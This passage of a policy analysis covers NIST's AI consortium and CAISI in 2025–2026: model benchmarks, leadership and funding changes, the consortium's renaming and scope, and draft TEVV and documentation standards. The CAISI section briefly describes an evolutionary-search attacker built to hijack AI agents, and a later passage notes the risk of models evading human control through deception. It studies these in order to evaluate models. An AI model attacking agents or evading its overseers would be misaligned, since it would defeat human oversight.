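| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |

The gaps are small on the first three, which are well-known public benchmarks, and large on the last two, which CAISI developed itself. (It estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking puzzles from a subset of them.) DeepSeek may have tuned V4 for the public tests, or those tests may have become too easy to separate good models, since two models that both score above 90% differ by less than 10 points. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them after seeing that they made DeepSeek look bad.

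To combine such scores into one number, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students. A model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI puts the results on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and V4 got 800. The difference of 460 multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, so on a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini got 749. It is roughly tied with V4, because the margins of error are 46 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 28 for V4.

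The "eight months behind" figure depends on how the fields tested are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to five: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. More weight on mathematics would shrink the lag, and more on cyber would increase it. The figure also excludes price. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best. The later result was awkward for a government promoting American AI, so its publication is some evidence that CAISI's staff were still reporting what they found.

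### Security tests and agreements with developers

CAISI does not treat a low attack success rate as proof that an agent is secure. Many benchmarks try a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. In March 2026, NIST told its outside advisers that CAISI had built a system that imitates such an attacker using evolutionary search. The system tries many attacks, keeps the ones that come closest to working, varies them and tries again. It measures the effort needed to break each model, which is a better indicator of security than whether a particular attack worked. CAISI also asked the public for advice on securing agents and received about 400 submissions.

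CAISI also coordinates other agencies' work on cyber, chemical and biological risks. Much less is public about the tests in these fields. That is partly unavoidable, because a detailed report on how a model helped someone make a toxin could help others do the same.

CAISI generally treats American developers' models more discreetly than Chinese ones. Its memoranda with American developers extend its access past a model's release and provide for sharing results confidentially so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The old institute signed the first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The March 2026 briefing mentions memoranda with frontier laboratories, apparently three, and others with the British institute and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government. CAISI also has research agreements with outside organizations,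 including METR, which tests AI agents; the think tank RAND; and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

Confidential sharing makes sense if the aim is to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, and companies might not cooperate otherwise. But outsiders can read about DeepSeek's weaknesses at length, while they have to take the testing of many American models on trust. This lack of public information became more important in June 2026, when CAISI gained a role in the government's testing of new models before release.

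### Money and leadership in 2026

ABC News reported that CAISI's budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's, which would put the British budget at roughly $80 million. NIST does not appear to publish a headcount for the center, but departures had reduced its staff by November. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The bill would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials.

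The government hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the next director left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The center became CAISSI that autumn because of President Trump's campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" at a briefing about a nationwide halt to flights.

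Control of the center was meanwhile moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), an October story based on reporting by The Information, said that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited those two to help run the center about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the government might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for lost independence if the center is supposed to tell the public how a model performed.

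In August, members of Congress began asking why the center no longer published its reports on how safely certain systems performed. In November, ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, at least for the end of the year. NIST's list of the center's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and two documents that use the new terminology. One gives practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The other is a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, open for comment until 22 February 2027. The list does not show whether the center withheld particular reports.

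### The international network

The network linking the national institutes also changed its name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and by early 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The old name no longer fitted two of its leading members, which had stopped calling themselves safety institutes. The network still publishes on how to measure and evaluate AI, and NIST later used "measurement" in much the same way when it rewrote the consortium's scope.

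### Which work survived

In Britain, the institute continued to test for weapons and cyber risks and to research loss of control after the change. It stopped working on bias, though other parts of government kept some of that work.

More of the American institute's technical work survived than readers of Lutnick's statement might expect. The hijacking tests go back to January 2025, when the old institute published its first experiments and shared its improved code. CAISI kept the method and built the automated attacker on it. In November 2024, the old institute had also set up the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal agencies, to test models for national security risks. According to NIST's page for *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, updated in May 2026, CAISI has expanded the taskforce to more than 10 agencies. Cooperation with Britain also continued. The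 two institutes had tested models together before release in late 2024, and NIST's list includes another joint project that seems to date from summer 2026.

The institute's guidelines on managing misuse were its main attempt to set out what a developer should do about a dangerous model. The second draft came out five days before Trump took office, and CAISI does not appear to have issued a final version. CAISI's later guidance has dealt more with how to run and report an evaluation, and mostly leaves developers to decide what to do about a bad result.

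## The May 2026 notice and what it changed

In a Federal Register notice of 29 May 2026 (91 FR 32007), NIST (2026) gave the consortium its new title, revised the scope of its research and reopened it to applicants, about a year and a half after applications had closed. The title had appeared before the notice. The White House used "NIST AI Consortium" in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the text of which is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. By March 2026 the consortium's main page on NIST's website had the same title, and in the briefing for its outside advisers that month, NIST listed a "re-envisioned NIST AI Consortium" among its coming projects.

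The White House picked the new name ten months before NIST published the list of the group's goals. NIST said in its press release that the name reflected the group's "augmented goals", which suggests that the goals came first. The explanation isn't false, because the line of the plan that named the group also gave it a purpose, but much of what NIST announced in May was a decision that others had made the previous summer.

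### The mandates that NIST cited

The notice's summary gives three grounds for the change: the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan. In the press release, NIST added a fourth, its own Strategy for American Technology Leadership in the 21st Century.

Only the Act is a law, and NIST had also relied on it in 2023, so the consortium's statutory basis hardly changed. Trump's order and plan have replaced Biden's Executive Order 14110, and a later president could revoke them just as quickly. NIST wrote that the plan "mandated" the consortium's work, which slightly overstates it, since the White House listed the item under "Recommended Policy Actions". An agency inside the executive branch will usually treat such a recommendation as an instruction, but the recommendation gives NIST no new legal power.

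The Act also fits the new vocabulary less well than the other grounds do. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) says the Act directed the agency to help organizations manage AI's risks and to promote "trustworthy and responsible development and use of AI systems". The summary of the 2026 notice cites the Act but uses neither "trustworthy" nor "responsible", and it includes the word "safety" only in the consortium's old name.

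The technology leadership strategy, which NIST first posted in September 2025, sets priorities for four years and describes the United States as in "a battle for global leadership". One of its aims is to speed up the adoption of American AI products by making measurements of their performance, reliability and security more consistent. This is the clearest explanation NIST has given of why a group devoted to measurement should also promote adoption. A hospital that cannot compare the error rates of two diagnostic tools may buy neither, and a test that both vendors accept would help it choose. The White House made a similar case in the Action Plan, attributing slow adoption in healthcare partly to distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for reducing risk.

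On this view, a safety test can also help sell a product, and often it can. But the two purposes lead to different choices about what to test first. The hospital mostly wants to know how a tool performs on a typical patient, while someone worried about misuse wants to know the worst that a determined user can get out of a model. The two purposes can also conflict over results. If a new test showed that a popular diagnostic tool missed tumors, hospitals would stop buying it. That finding could be the most valuable thing the consortium ever produced, but it would count as a setback for adoption, at least for a while.

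### The AI Action Plan's other instructions to NIST

The recommendation about the consortium is the last of five under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". The others include guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves, support for the science of measuring AI models, and meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to share what they have learned about evaluation. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House asked NIST to lead efforts in sectors such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. These efforts are meant to speed up the development of national standards and to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

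In the March 2026 briefing, NIST listed several more tasks: helping create technical standards for high-security AI data centers, maintaining national security evaluations, and considering turning its program for testing deepfake detectors, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark.

In the most openly political instruction, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. As of August 2026, NIST's website still listed a revised version as in progress.

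How much this will alter the framework depends on how literally NIST takes it. The framework describes trustworthy AI by seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful biases managed

The list names none of the unwanted subjects, so NIST could delete some sentences and leave the framework's structure alone. A more cautious editor might also remove fairness as too close to equity, or its remarks about harm to "the planet" as too close to climate change.

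The framework's revision matters to the consortium because the two used to be closely connected. In the founding notice, NIST asked members for models and data that would help make AI safe and trustworthy "through the AI risk management framework", and promised that some of the results would advance the framework's roadmap. The current membership application page, which NIST last updated on 20 October 2026, doesn't mention the framework. Politics may be the reason, but there is also a practical one, since it is hard to recruit people to carry out a document that the agency is still rewriting.

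The administration has made uneven progress on the overall plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations and found that by 27 August the government had produced a finished public output for seven and partly carried out another 54. The audit could not verify any progress on 33. It found the strongest record where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. By that measure, renaming a consortium is easier than getting hundreds of organizations to do research together.

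### One sentence and its endings

A single sentence about the consortium's purpose runs through the official texts from 2023 to 2026, and its beginning has barely changed. The consortium is to help establish "a new measurement science" that will identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". The White House copied most of this from the Biden-era notice into the Action Plan, and NIST then carried it into the new notice. The successive writers altered what the techniques and metrics are supposed to promote:

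| Date | Text | What they are to promote |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Founding notice | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | "the development of AI" |
| March 2026 | Consortium's web page | "the development and use of AI" |
| May 2026 | New notice | "the development and use of AI" |
| July 2026 | Statement that members may make in public | "innovative and secure development and use of AI" |
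| October 2026 | Application page | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

(The last row reflects the government's later campaign to replace the term "AI".)

The White House removed "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible". It also removed "use", which NIST restored, presumably because adoption is a kind of use. Under the old ending, a metric that persuaded a developer to hold back a dangerous model would plainly have served the consortium's purpose. A member would now have to make the reasonable argument, unnecessary in 2023, that people will use more AI in the long run if they know someone is catching the dangerous models.

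A less noticed cut may matter more. The 2023 sentence also said the work was particularly for "the most advanced AI systems, such as the most capable foundation models". Neither the Action Plan's version nor the 2026 notice's includes anything similar. The wording no longer gives a model that might help someone build a weapon priority over software that spots diseased crops in photographs.

NIST's July 2026 statement for members uses the word "secure", which brings back part of what "safe" had covered. A secure system resists attacks and attempts to misuse it. But a chatbot may be secure and still give an honest user the wrong dose of a medicine, which most people would call unsafe.

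### Burkhardt's statement

The press release quotes Craig Burkhardt, NIST's deputy director, as saying that NIST wants "to encourage more extraordinary AI technological innovations" by expanding its measurement work with the help of the wider community. FedScoop quoted the line as well. It is a shortened version of a sentence from the 2023 notice, which gave four reasons for expanding the same work:

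- to manage the broad risks of AI
- to help protect "the public and our planet"
- to reduce market uncertainties
- to encourage "even more extraordinary" innovations

Burkhardt's version has only the last. The rest of the sentence is almost unchanged, except that NIST "is expanding" its measurement work in the 2023 text and "is seeking to expand" it in Burkhardt's.

One could read this as a deliberate removal of safety, and the missing "planet" fits the administration's dislike of references to climate change. The omission of the third reason, reducing market uncertainties, fits less well, because a government that wants companies to adopt AI should favor that goal. Whoever prepared the quotation may have wanted a short sentence about innovation, but they still chose to leave out both clauses about risk and protection.

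The other sentence that the release attributes to Burkhardt is an invitation to organizations to help with "the challenges associated with the development and deployment of AI". NIST used almost the same phrase in the 2023 summary, where it explained that many of those challenges came from Biden's order and from the roadmap for the risk framework. Burkhardt's statement does not define the challenges.

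In the 2026 notice, NIST also described the old consortium's work in the new terms, saying that it brought organizations together to develop guidelines and standards for AI measurement, "laying a foundation for global AI metrology". That is a fair account of part of the original plan. But in 2023 NIST had said that much of the research would center on "safer, more trustworthy AI systems". The later summary leaves this out, and only the consortium's old name hints at it.

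### The expertise that NIST wants

In 2023 NIST listed 17 fields in which members could contribute expertise. The application page of October 2026 lists 11. Ten of the old fields remain, seven have gone and one is new:

| Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data documentation | AI safety | Security vulnerabilities |
| Metrology | Trustworthy AI | |
| Governance | Responsible AI | |
| System design and development | Red-teaming | |
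| System deployment | Human-AI teaming and interaction | |
| TEVV | Socio-technical methods | |
| Explainability and interpretability | Fairness | |
| Workforce skills | | |
| Psychometrics | | |
| Economic analysis | | |

Some of the seven losses are more serious than others. "AI safety", "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" are broad labels, and an organization that tests models for dangerous abilities can describe the same staff as experts in TEVV. Most red-teamers can list their expertise under "security vulnerabilities" instead, but some red-teaming has little to do with security in the usual sense. For example, a tester might pose as a lonely teenager to see whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

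The other three have no obvious replacement. Specialists in fairness measure whether a system treats groups of people differently. Those in human-AI teaming study what happens when, for example, a radiologist trusts a program too much and stops checking its answers. Specialists in socio-technical methods study a system together with the organization that uses it, since a tool can pass every laboratory test and still fail in a hospital where nobody has time to read its warnings. That knowledge would be useful to a group that wants to promote adoption, so omitting it seems unwise even by the administration's own standards.

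The list probably influences who applies. On the form, NIST asks each organization what expertise it mainly intends to bring, and a civil rights group that audits hiring software would struggle to find a suitable answer. Nothing on the page bars such a group from applying, and it could choose TEVV or governance. Existing members don't have to reapply, so NIST has not expelled anyone for working on fairness. Any effect of the list will appear gradually in the mix of new members.

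### Less openness on paper

In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent and provide a hub for interested parties". The promise was still on the consortium's web page in March 2026. The application page has a very similar sentence about providing a hub but omits "open and transparent". According to that page, NIST will give members the complete list of ongoing activities, with goals and outcomes.

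The new wording is at least more candid, since NIST had published little about the consortium's work even while promising openness. Members should also now get an overview, which would help a small organization decide where to spend its time. But the arrangement gives no information to the outsiders who had complained that they could not find out what the group was doing.

### The new focus areas

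NIST no longer organizes the consortium's scope around the nine tasks of 2023. It uses "focus areas" instead. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the notice on a website that tracks federal rules, lists 13 of them. NIST calls the areas in the notice examples, so there may be others. Most have a close relative among the 2023 tasks, among the Action Plan's instructions, or in both:

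| Focus area | Related task in 2023 | Related item in the AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Evaluating capabilities that could cause harm | National security evaluations |
| Cybersecurity | Secure development of generative AI | National security evaluations |
| Evaluation methods | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluation | Science of measuring AI models |
| Authenticating digital content | The same | Deepfake guideline and benchmark |
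| Law enforcement and forensic science | No close match | Deepfake guideline and benchmark |
| Healthcare, energy and agriculture | No close match | Standards and productivity by sector |
| High-security AI data centers | No close match | Data center standards |
| Privacy engineering | Machine learning that protects private data | No close match |
| Post-deployment monitoring | No close match | No close match |
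| Communication; automation | No close match | No close match |

The matches are approximate, and NIST has not published its reasons for choosing each area. On the application page, it says only that it based the application areas on "current domestic priorities" and added measurement science areas useful across many fields. It also warns that activities may change with the government's priorities.

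Work on content authentication continued after the change of administration because both administrations wanted it, for somewhat different reasons. In 2023 the concern was that the public could not tell real images from synthetic ones, while the Action Plan focuses on evidence. A forensic examiner may have to tell a court whether a recording is genuine, but according to the March briefing, people have limited trust in the existing tools because nobody has benchmarked them properly. NIST had set up a pilot group of forensic experts and planned to release a first kit of tools, data and tests in September 2026.

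Post-deployment monitoring means watching an AI system after its release, when people may use it in ways that testers did not foresee. The sooner developers learn about a new kind of misuse, the more they can do about it. Monitoring was not one of the nine tasks, but Tabassi and Taylor had put it under capability evaluation in their November 2023 workshop slides, and NIST had published a document on it by March 2026. Its inclusion in the notice is some evidence against the idea that NIST dropped everything related to safety.

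The main novelty is the inclusion of healthcare, energy and agriculture. None of the nine original tasks was about a particular industry, and none called for measuring the benefits of AI. To measure productivity, researchers might time nurses as they write discharge summaries with and without an AI assistant, then have doctors who don't know which is which check both sets for mistakes. This is proper measurement science, but it answers a different question from most of those NIST asked in 2023. It is also quite hard, because the nurses may get faster with practice, or the time saved in writing may go into correcting errors later.

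"Automation" may refer to the AI agents for manufacturing that NIST wants to encourage in its technology strategy. "Communication" could mean telephone networks or something else.

### Separate groups for national security research

PolicyRisk reports that NIST and eligible members will conduct any research related to national security in separate groups. NIST alone will decide who takes part, and participants will have to meet additional requirements for managing risks and protecting the research. NIST left the requirements for classified and other national security work to be settled after the consortium's launch. The founding notice had no such arrangement.

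Without a small group of vetted participants, the consortium would be a poor place for this research, because it has hundreds of members and NIST encourages organizations outside the United States to apply. If researchers find that a certain series of questions gets a model to explain how to make a toxin more stable, those who build safeguards need the exact questions, but sending them to every member would be reckless. The vetted participants can share them within their group.

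The drawback is that the research closest to what many people mean by AI safety could end up in the least visible part of the consortium. "Sole discretion" also means that NIST does not have to explain why it chose one member over another. A university laboratory could join hoping to work on biological risks and never get into the relevant group. NIST worded the provision as a possibility, so it does not prove that any such group exists.

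### Whether the scope grew

NIST says the consortium has broader goals and is continuing earlier work. In the May release, NIST said the consortium would continue "some of its previous work", but in the FAQ at the end of July, it said "much" of that work would continue. In the FAQ, NIST also added standards, investment and security to the list of interests, which had been measurement, innovation and adoption.

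Most of the press focused on the removal of "safety" from the name. MLex, a regulatory news service, included "dropping 'safety' from title" in the headline of *US NIST renames AI consortium and seeks new members*. FedScoop wrote that the Action Plan's sentence about the consortium was "continuing the trend away from safety" and attributed the new name and scope to that recommendation. The National cited the 2024 Republican platform, in which the party accused Biden's order of imposing "radical left-wing ideas" and promised to repeal it and to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". ANSI (2026), the American National Standards Institute, took no side and told its readers how to apply.

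Neither FedScoop nor The National quoted a consortium member or an outside critic, so their interpretation rests on the documents and the political background. Advocacy groups had commented far more on the renaming of the safety institute a year earlier, perhaps because they cared less about the consortium or were no longer surprised by such changes.

NIST is right that the scope is wider on paper. It deleted "safe and trustworthy" from a sentence about AI, so the consortium can now study whether a chatbot saves a farmer time, and it can still study whether a model is dangerous. But NIST mentioned no extra money or staff in the release. Members cover their own costs, and any engineer they assign to farming is unavailable for other work. Because resources are limited, the consortium's priorities matter more than its permitted scope.

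The six task groups that NIST announced are the best guide to its first priorities. They cover zero drafts on TEVV; annotation for AI risks and validity; evaluation and measurement methods; the limitations of generative AI (a group called BENGAL); documentation cards; and chemical and biological security. Only the last is an old group that NIST says it is restarting. No group is now named for red-teaming or synthetic content, although content authentication is still a focus area. NIST therefore seems to have kept only some of the old groups' work, unless one counts any work on evaluation as a continuation of it.

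None of the six is devoted to farming, energy or healthcare either, so the expansion that NIST advertised had hardly begun. Nor is any devoted to "AI-enabled science", which the release says the consortium will invest in. The phrase matches a heading in the Action Plan, under which the White House recommended automated laboratories and the release of more scientific data, work very different from writing templates for documenting AI models.

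The press reading is accurate about the language, and about fairness and the social side of AI, which NIST no longer asks members to know about. It is less accurate about weapons and cyberattacks, which are still on the list. It is hardest to judge on the risk that an AI system might escape its developers' control. Biden's order had listed evading human control through deception as one danger of dual-use models, and evaluating harmful capabilities was one of the consortium's original tasks. None of the 13 focus areas mentions this risk, though work on it could fit under evaluation methods.

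The White House's Action Plan acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommended a program on interpretability, control and robustness under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, but gave the consortium no part in it. The consortium's scope seems to have shifted more than it expanded, moving toward ordinary uses of AI and the measurement of its benefits and leaving the gravest risks to a few specialized groups or to other agencies.

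### Who runs it now

In 2023 organizations applied to the consortium through the safety institute's website and email address, but the consortium now has its own email address. NIST refers to an unnamed "NIST Consortium Manager" in the FAQ. Its Technology Partnerships Office sends and amends members' agreements, and its membership engagement staff deal with the press office when a member wants to publish an article.

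It is less clear which part of NIST directs the research. The March briefing listed the consortium among CAISI's partnerships, but the contact on the application form is on the staff list for NIST's AI Research, Measurement, and Standards unit. That person may only handle the paperwork. If the unit runs the consortium, the consortium has moved away from the body it was created to support. This would give it some distance from CAISI's recent troubles, including the informal reporting to the White House that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described in November.

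NIST promised to begin reviewing new applications within 60 days of the notice, by 28 July, and then to hold reviews about twice a year. By the end of July it had sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements. It expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026.

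## The task groups on standards, documentation and measurement

Four of the consortium's six task groups continue projects that NIST started before it renamed the consortium. They cover a draft standard for AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), templates for documenting AI, human annotation for the ARIA program, and open problems in evaluation. In each case NIST staff do much of the work, and it is hard to tell how much the consortium contributes.

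### From outline to international standard

NIST announced its zero drafts project in March 2025 in response to two complaints. People who work with AI standards had told the agency that they needed the standards soon, and also that the writing had to involve many kinds of experts who don't usually take part. As NIST notes, it is hard to do both at once, since a committee that consults more people usually takes longer. NIST's answer is to do much of the consulting first and hand the committee a nearly complete text. The process has five steps:

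1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones to take up.
2. It publishes an outline.
3. After a round of comments, it publishes a full draft.
4. It revises the draft in further rounds.
5. It submits the result to a standards body.

The standards body in this case is INCITS/AI, a private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of two international organizations, ISO and IEC. INCITS/AI must decide to propose the text, and SC 42 must then accept it as a project. SC 42's members can rewrite the text after that, and NIST expects to be one of many contributors at that stage. A company that loses an argument over a clause at NIST can therefore raise it again later. The early draft still matters, because people who want to change a complete text usually have to persuade others that something is wrong with it.

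NIST proposed four topics and chose two: testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and the documentation of datasets and models. It set aside the other two, which were technical measures against the risks of synthetic content and a map of the terms for an AI system's parts. NIST published outlines on both chosen topics in the summer of 2025, well before the renaming.

*AI Standards Zero Drafts*, by Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards, lists four sources of input for the project: the consortium, email, listening sessions hosted by outside organizations, and a working group of federal agencies. Anyone can send an email, so organizations can give input without joining the consortium, though members may have more influence over the wording. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) describes a method of holding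 workshops and then having small teams write drafts based on the discussions, and gives the consortium as an example. This is one of the few public descriptions of how the consortium's members work.

### What the TEVV draft asks of an evaluator

NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the TEVV draft begins with how the four terms relate. Evaluation is the broadest, and testing is one way to do it, as are interviews and surveys. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, so a team could validate a product partly by interviewing its users.

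The outline is a framework for planning an evaluation and leaves the choice of methods to the evaluator, because NIST thinks the methods are changing too fast to standardize. A hospital that wants software to sort emergency patients by urgency would go through roughly these steps:

1. Set objectives with the people concerned. Nurses may want early warnings, while managers want shorter queues. The outline's list of typical concerns includes security, physical safety, misuse, privacy and efficiency.
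2. Turn the objectives into criteria. "Don't overlook dangerously ill patients" could become "flag at least 90% of the patients who will need intensive care within 24 hours".
3. Choose methods. The hospital can test the 90% target on old patient records, but to find out whether nurses understand the warnings, it has to watch or ask them.
4. Check that the plan can support a conclusion, given the sample and the budget. Records from July would say little about how the software copes with the flu season.
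5. Carry out the plan by a fixed procedure, using assessors with enough resources and independence.
6. Report the results along with their uncertainty, what the team could not measure, and why it made its main choices.
7. Act on the findings, and evaluate again when the software or its surroundings change.

The second step is probably the easiest to get wrong. In NIST's example, an organization wants a secure system but checks only the security of the model inside it. Even if the model resists every attack, an intruder could copy patient records from an unprotected server. NIST also concedes that TEVV methods may never fully settle whether some objectives are met, especially heavily debated ones about ethical behavior.

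Evaluators of ordinary software often test each part separately and then test how the parts fit together. This works less well for AI because a large model's behavior is hard to analyze, the model may affect the software around it in unexpected ways, and people may use the whole system differently in a hospital than in a laboratory. The number of situations to test also grows quickly. Ten patient characteristics with four possible values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Evaluators therefore have to rely on samples and probabilities. NIST says that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is generally not achievable for large models.

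The outline puts most specific methods, including red-teaming, in an appendix or leaves them out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected and asked NIST to make adversarial testing a foundation of the draft. NIST has some reason to be careful, since people in AI use "red teaming" inconsistently and in ways that conflict with its use in other fields. But the objection shows that demand for red-teaming extends beyond safety advocates.

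Comments on the outline closed on 12 September 2025. As of 30 July 2026, NIST's project page still offered only the outline, so the TEVV draft was at the second of the five steps. NIST's presentations can suggest more progress. In *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, Schlenoff (2026), who heads the NIST division for AI research, measurement and standards, writes that the agency had released two initial zero drafts for comment, one of them on TEVV.

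In August 2026 NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a separate document on the same subject that is easy to mistake for the missing draft. It presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organization's objectives. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. For the triage software, an event might be a simulated night shift, a tool might be a questionnaire for the nurses, and a block might concern how far they trust the warnings. The framework covers many kinds of AI and includes a worked example, so it may be more useful to a hospital than the outline. NIST took comments until 6 October, and its announcement doesn't mention the consortium.

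Work on the TEVV draft therefore began before the renaming, which gave it a dedicated task group. NIST says the group will give people "tools to determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements". To do that, the group would also have to write the methods that the 2025 outline leaves open.

### What the documentation templates require

The documentation draft is further along. A documentation card describes a dataset or model in a standard format. NIST's *Extended Outline*, published in September 2025, already contained templates. The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September.

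The dataset and model templates share six fields: identifying details, intended use, usage rights, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance (the policies the provider followed). The dataset template adds a field for what the data contain and where they came from. The model template adds one for design and one for training. Only the identifying details are mandatory. A longer version, the "default profile", divides the fields into dozens of subfields and requires or recommends more of them.

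Below is part of a card for an imagined model for the hospital's triage software, with the status that the default profile gives each item in this case:

| Item | Status | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Required | Predicts whether an adult emergency patient will need intensive care within 24 hours, from age, vital signs and main complaint |
| Documentation version | Required | 3 |
| Model version and release date | Recommended | 2.1, 1 September 2026 |
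| License | Required | Paid license for hospitals, no resale |
| Intended task | Recommended | Helping nurses decide whom to see first |
| Out-of-scope use | Optional | Children; decisions to send patients home |
| Training data | Recommended | 410,000 visits to three city hospitals, 2019–2024 (see separate dataset card) |
| Test results | Recommended | At a fourth hospital, flagged 372 of 400 patients who needed intensive care (93%) and 690 of 4,600 who did not (15%) |
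| Reliability of results | Optional | Margin of error of 2.5 points on the 93% |
| Performance limits | Recommended | Flagged only 88 of 100 patients over 65 who needed intensive care |
| Risk analysis | Recommended | Nurses may delay care for patients whom the model misses |
| Monitoring | Recommended | Monthly comparison of predictions with intensive care admissions |

(The license is mandatory because outsiders use the model under specific terms. The risk analysis is recommended on the assumption that similar models have publicly documented harms.)

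A hospital with many elderly patients would see from the card that it should look more closely before buying. But the provider could delete every test result, the risk analysis and the monitoring plan, and the card would still conform to the default profile. The profile is stricter about datasets. The provider of a dataset with a defined purpose must describe how it checked the data's quality, and must include a risk analysis if the dataset or similar ones have caused publicly documented harm. For a model with the same history, the profile only recommends the analysis.

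One argument for so few requirements is that small developers may give up on a form that takes weeks to fill in. Another is that public details can help attackers or expose patients' private information. Anyone can also write a stricter profile for a particular use, which can make optional fields mandatory but can't relax the basic template's requirements. A group of hospitals could write one that requires test results by age group and then buy only models that conform to it. The draft's effect will probably depend more on what buyers demand than on NIST's defaults.

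### Systems, tests and the consortium's share

The July draft covers the model but not the system around it. For the triage software, it omits the screen that shows the warning, the rule for when a nurse may override it, and any program that checks the output. Two hospitals could use the same model, one with a loud alarm and the other with a small gray icon, and have identical cards. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, criticized this decision, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practices for whole systems are less mature, and leave the subject to future work. They also say they found no principled way to include some parts of a system and exclude others.

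There is no separate card for tests either. The model template has room for methods, data, results and outside evaluations, and the TEVV outline lists what a test report should explain, such as how far its results apply in other settings. A card for tests could combine the two. In September 2025, NIST was asking reviewers how to work TEVV into the templates.

NIST's description of the documentation task group includes systems and TEVV as well as datasets and models, so the group is supposed to fill both gaps. This is the clearest addition since the renaming, at least as a plan. The existing templates are older, and NIST staff describe their origin differently. Two of them, Bajcsy and Keyrouz, say that the consortium prepared the September 2025 version. If so, the templates are among the old consortium's few public results, along with the lessons on tool use. But the July 2026 draft has two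 NIST authors, and its foreword credits community input without naming the consortium.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz also studied how developers currently document models. On 22 December 2025, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had 2,305,649 models, of which 753,881, about a third, had no documentation files. The researchers compared the headings and words in the existing files with NIST's templates, and they propose updating the templates regularly to match what developers write. This would help NIST notice new terms and practices, but common practices can be poor ones. If few developers report who labeled their data, for example, NIST has a reason to keep asking for that information.

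In a sample of 16 model cards, Bajcsy and Keyrouz saw no relation between how elaborate a card's headings were and how often the model was downloaded. Downloads ranged from zero to about 149 million. They judged this by eye, and a long card may still be a bad one, so the result is weak evidence on whether good documentation attracts users.

### Three kinds of test in ARIA

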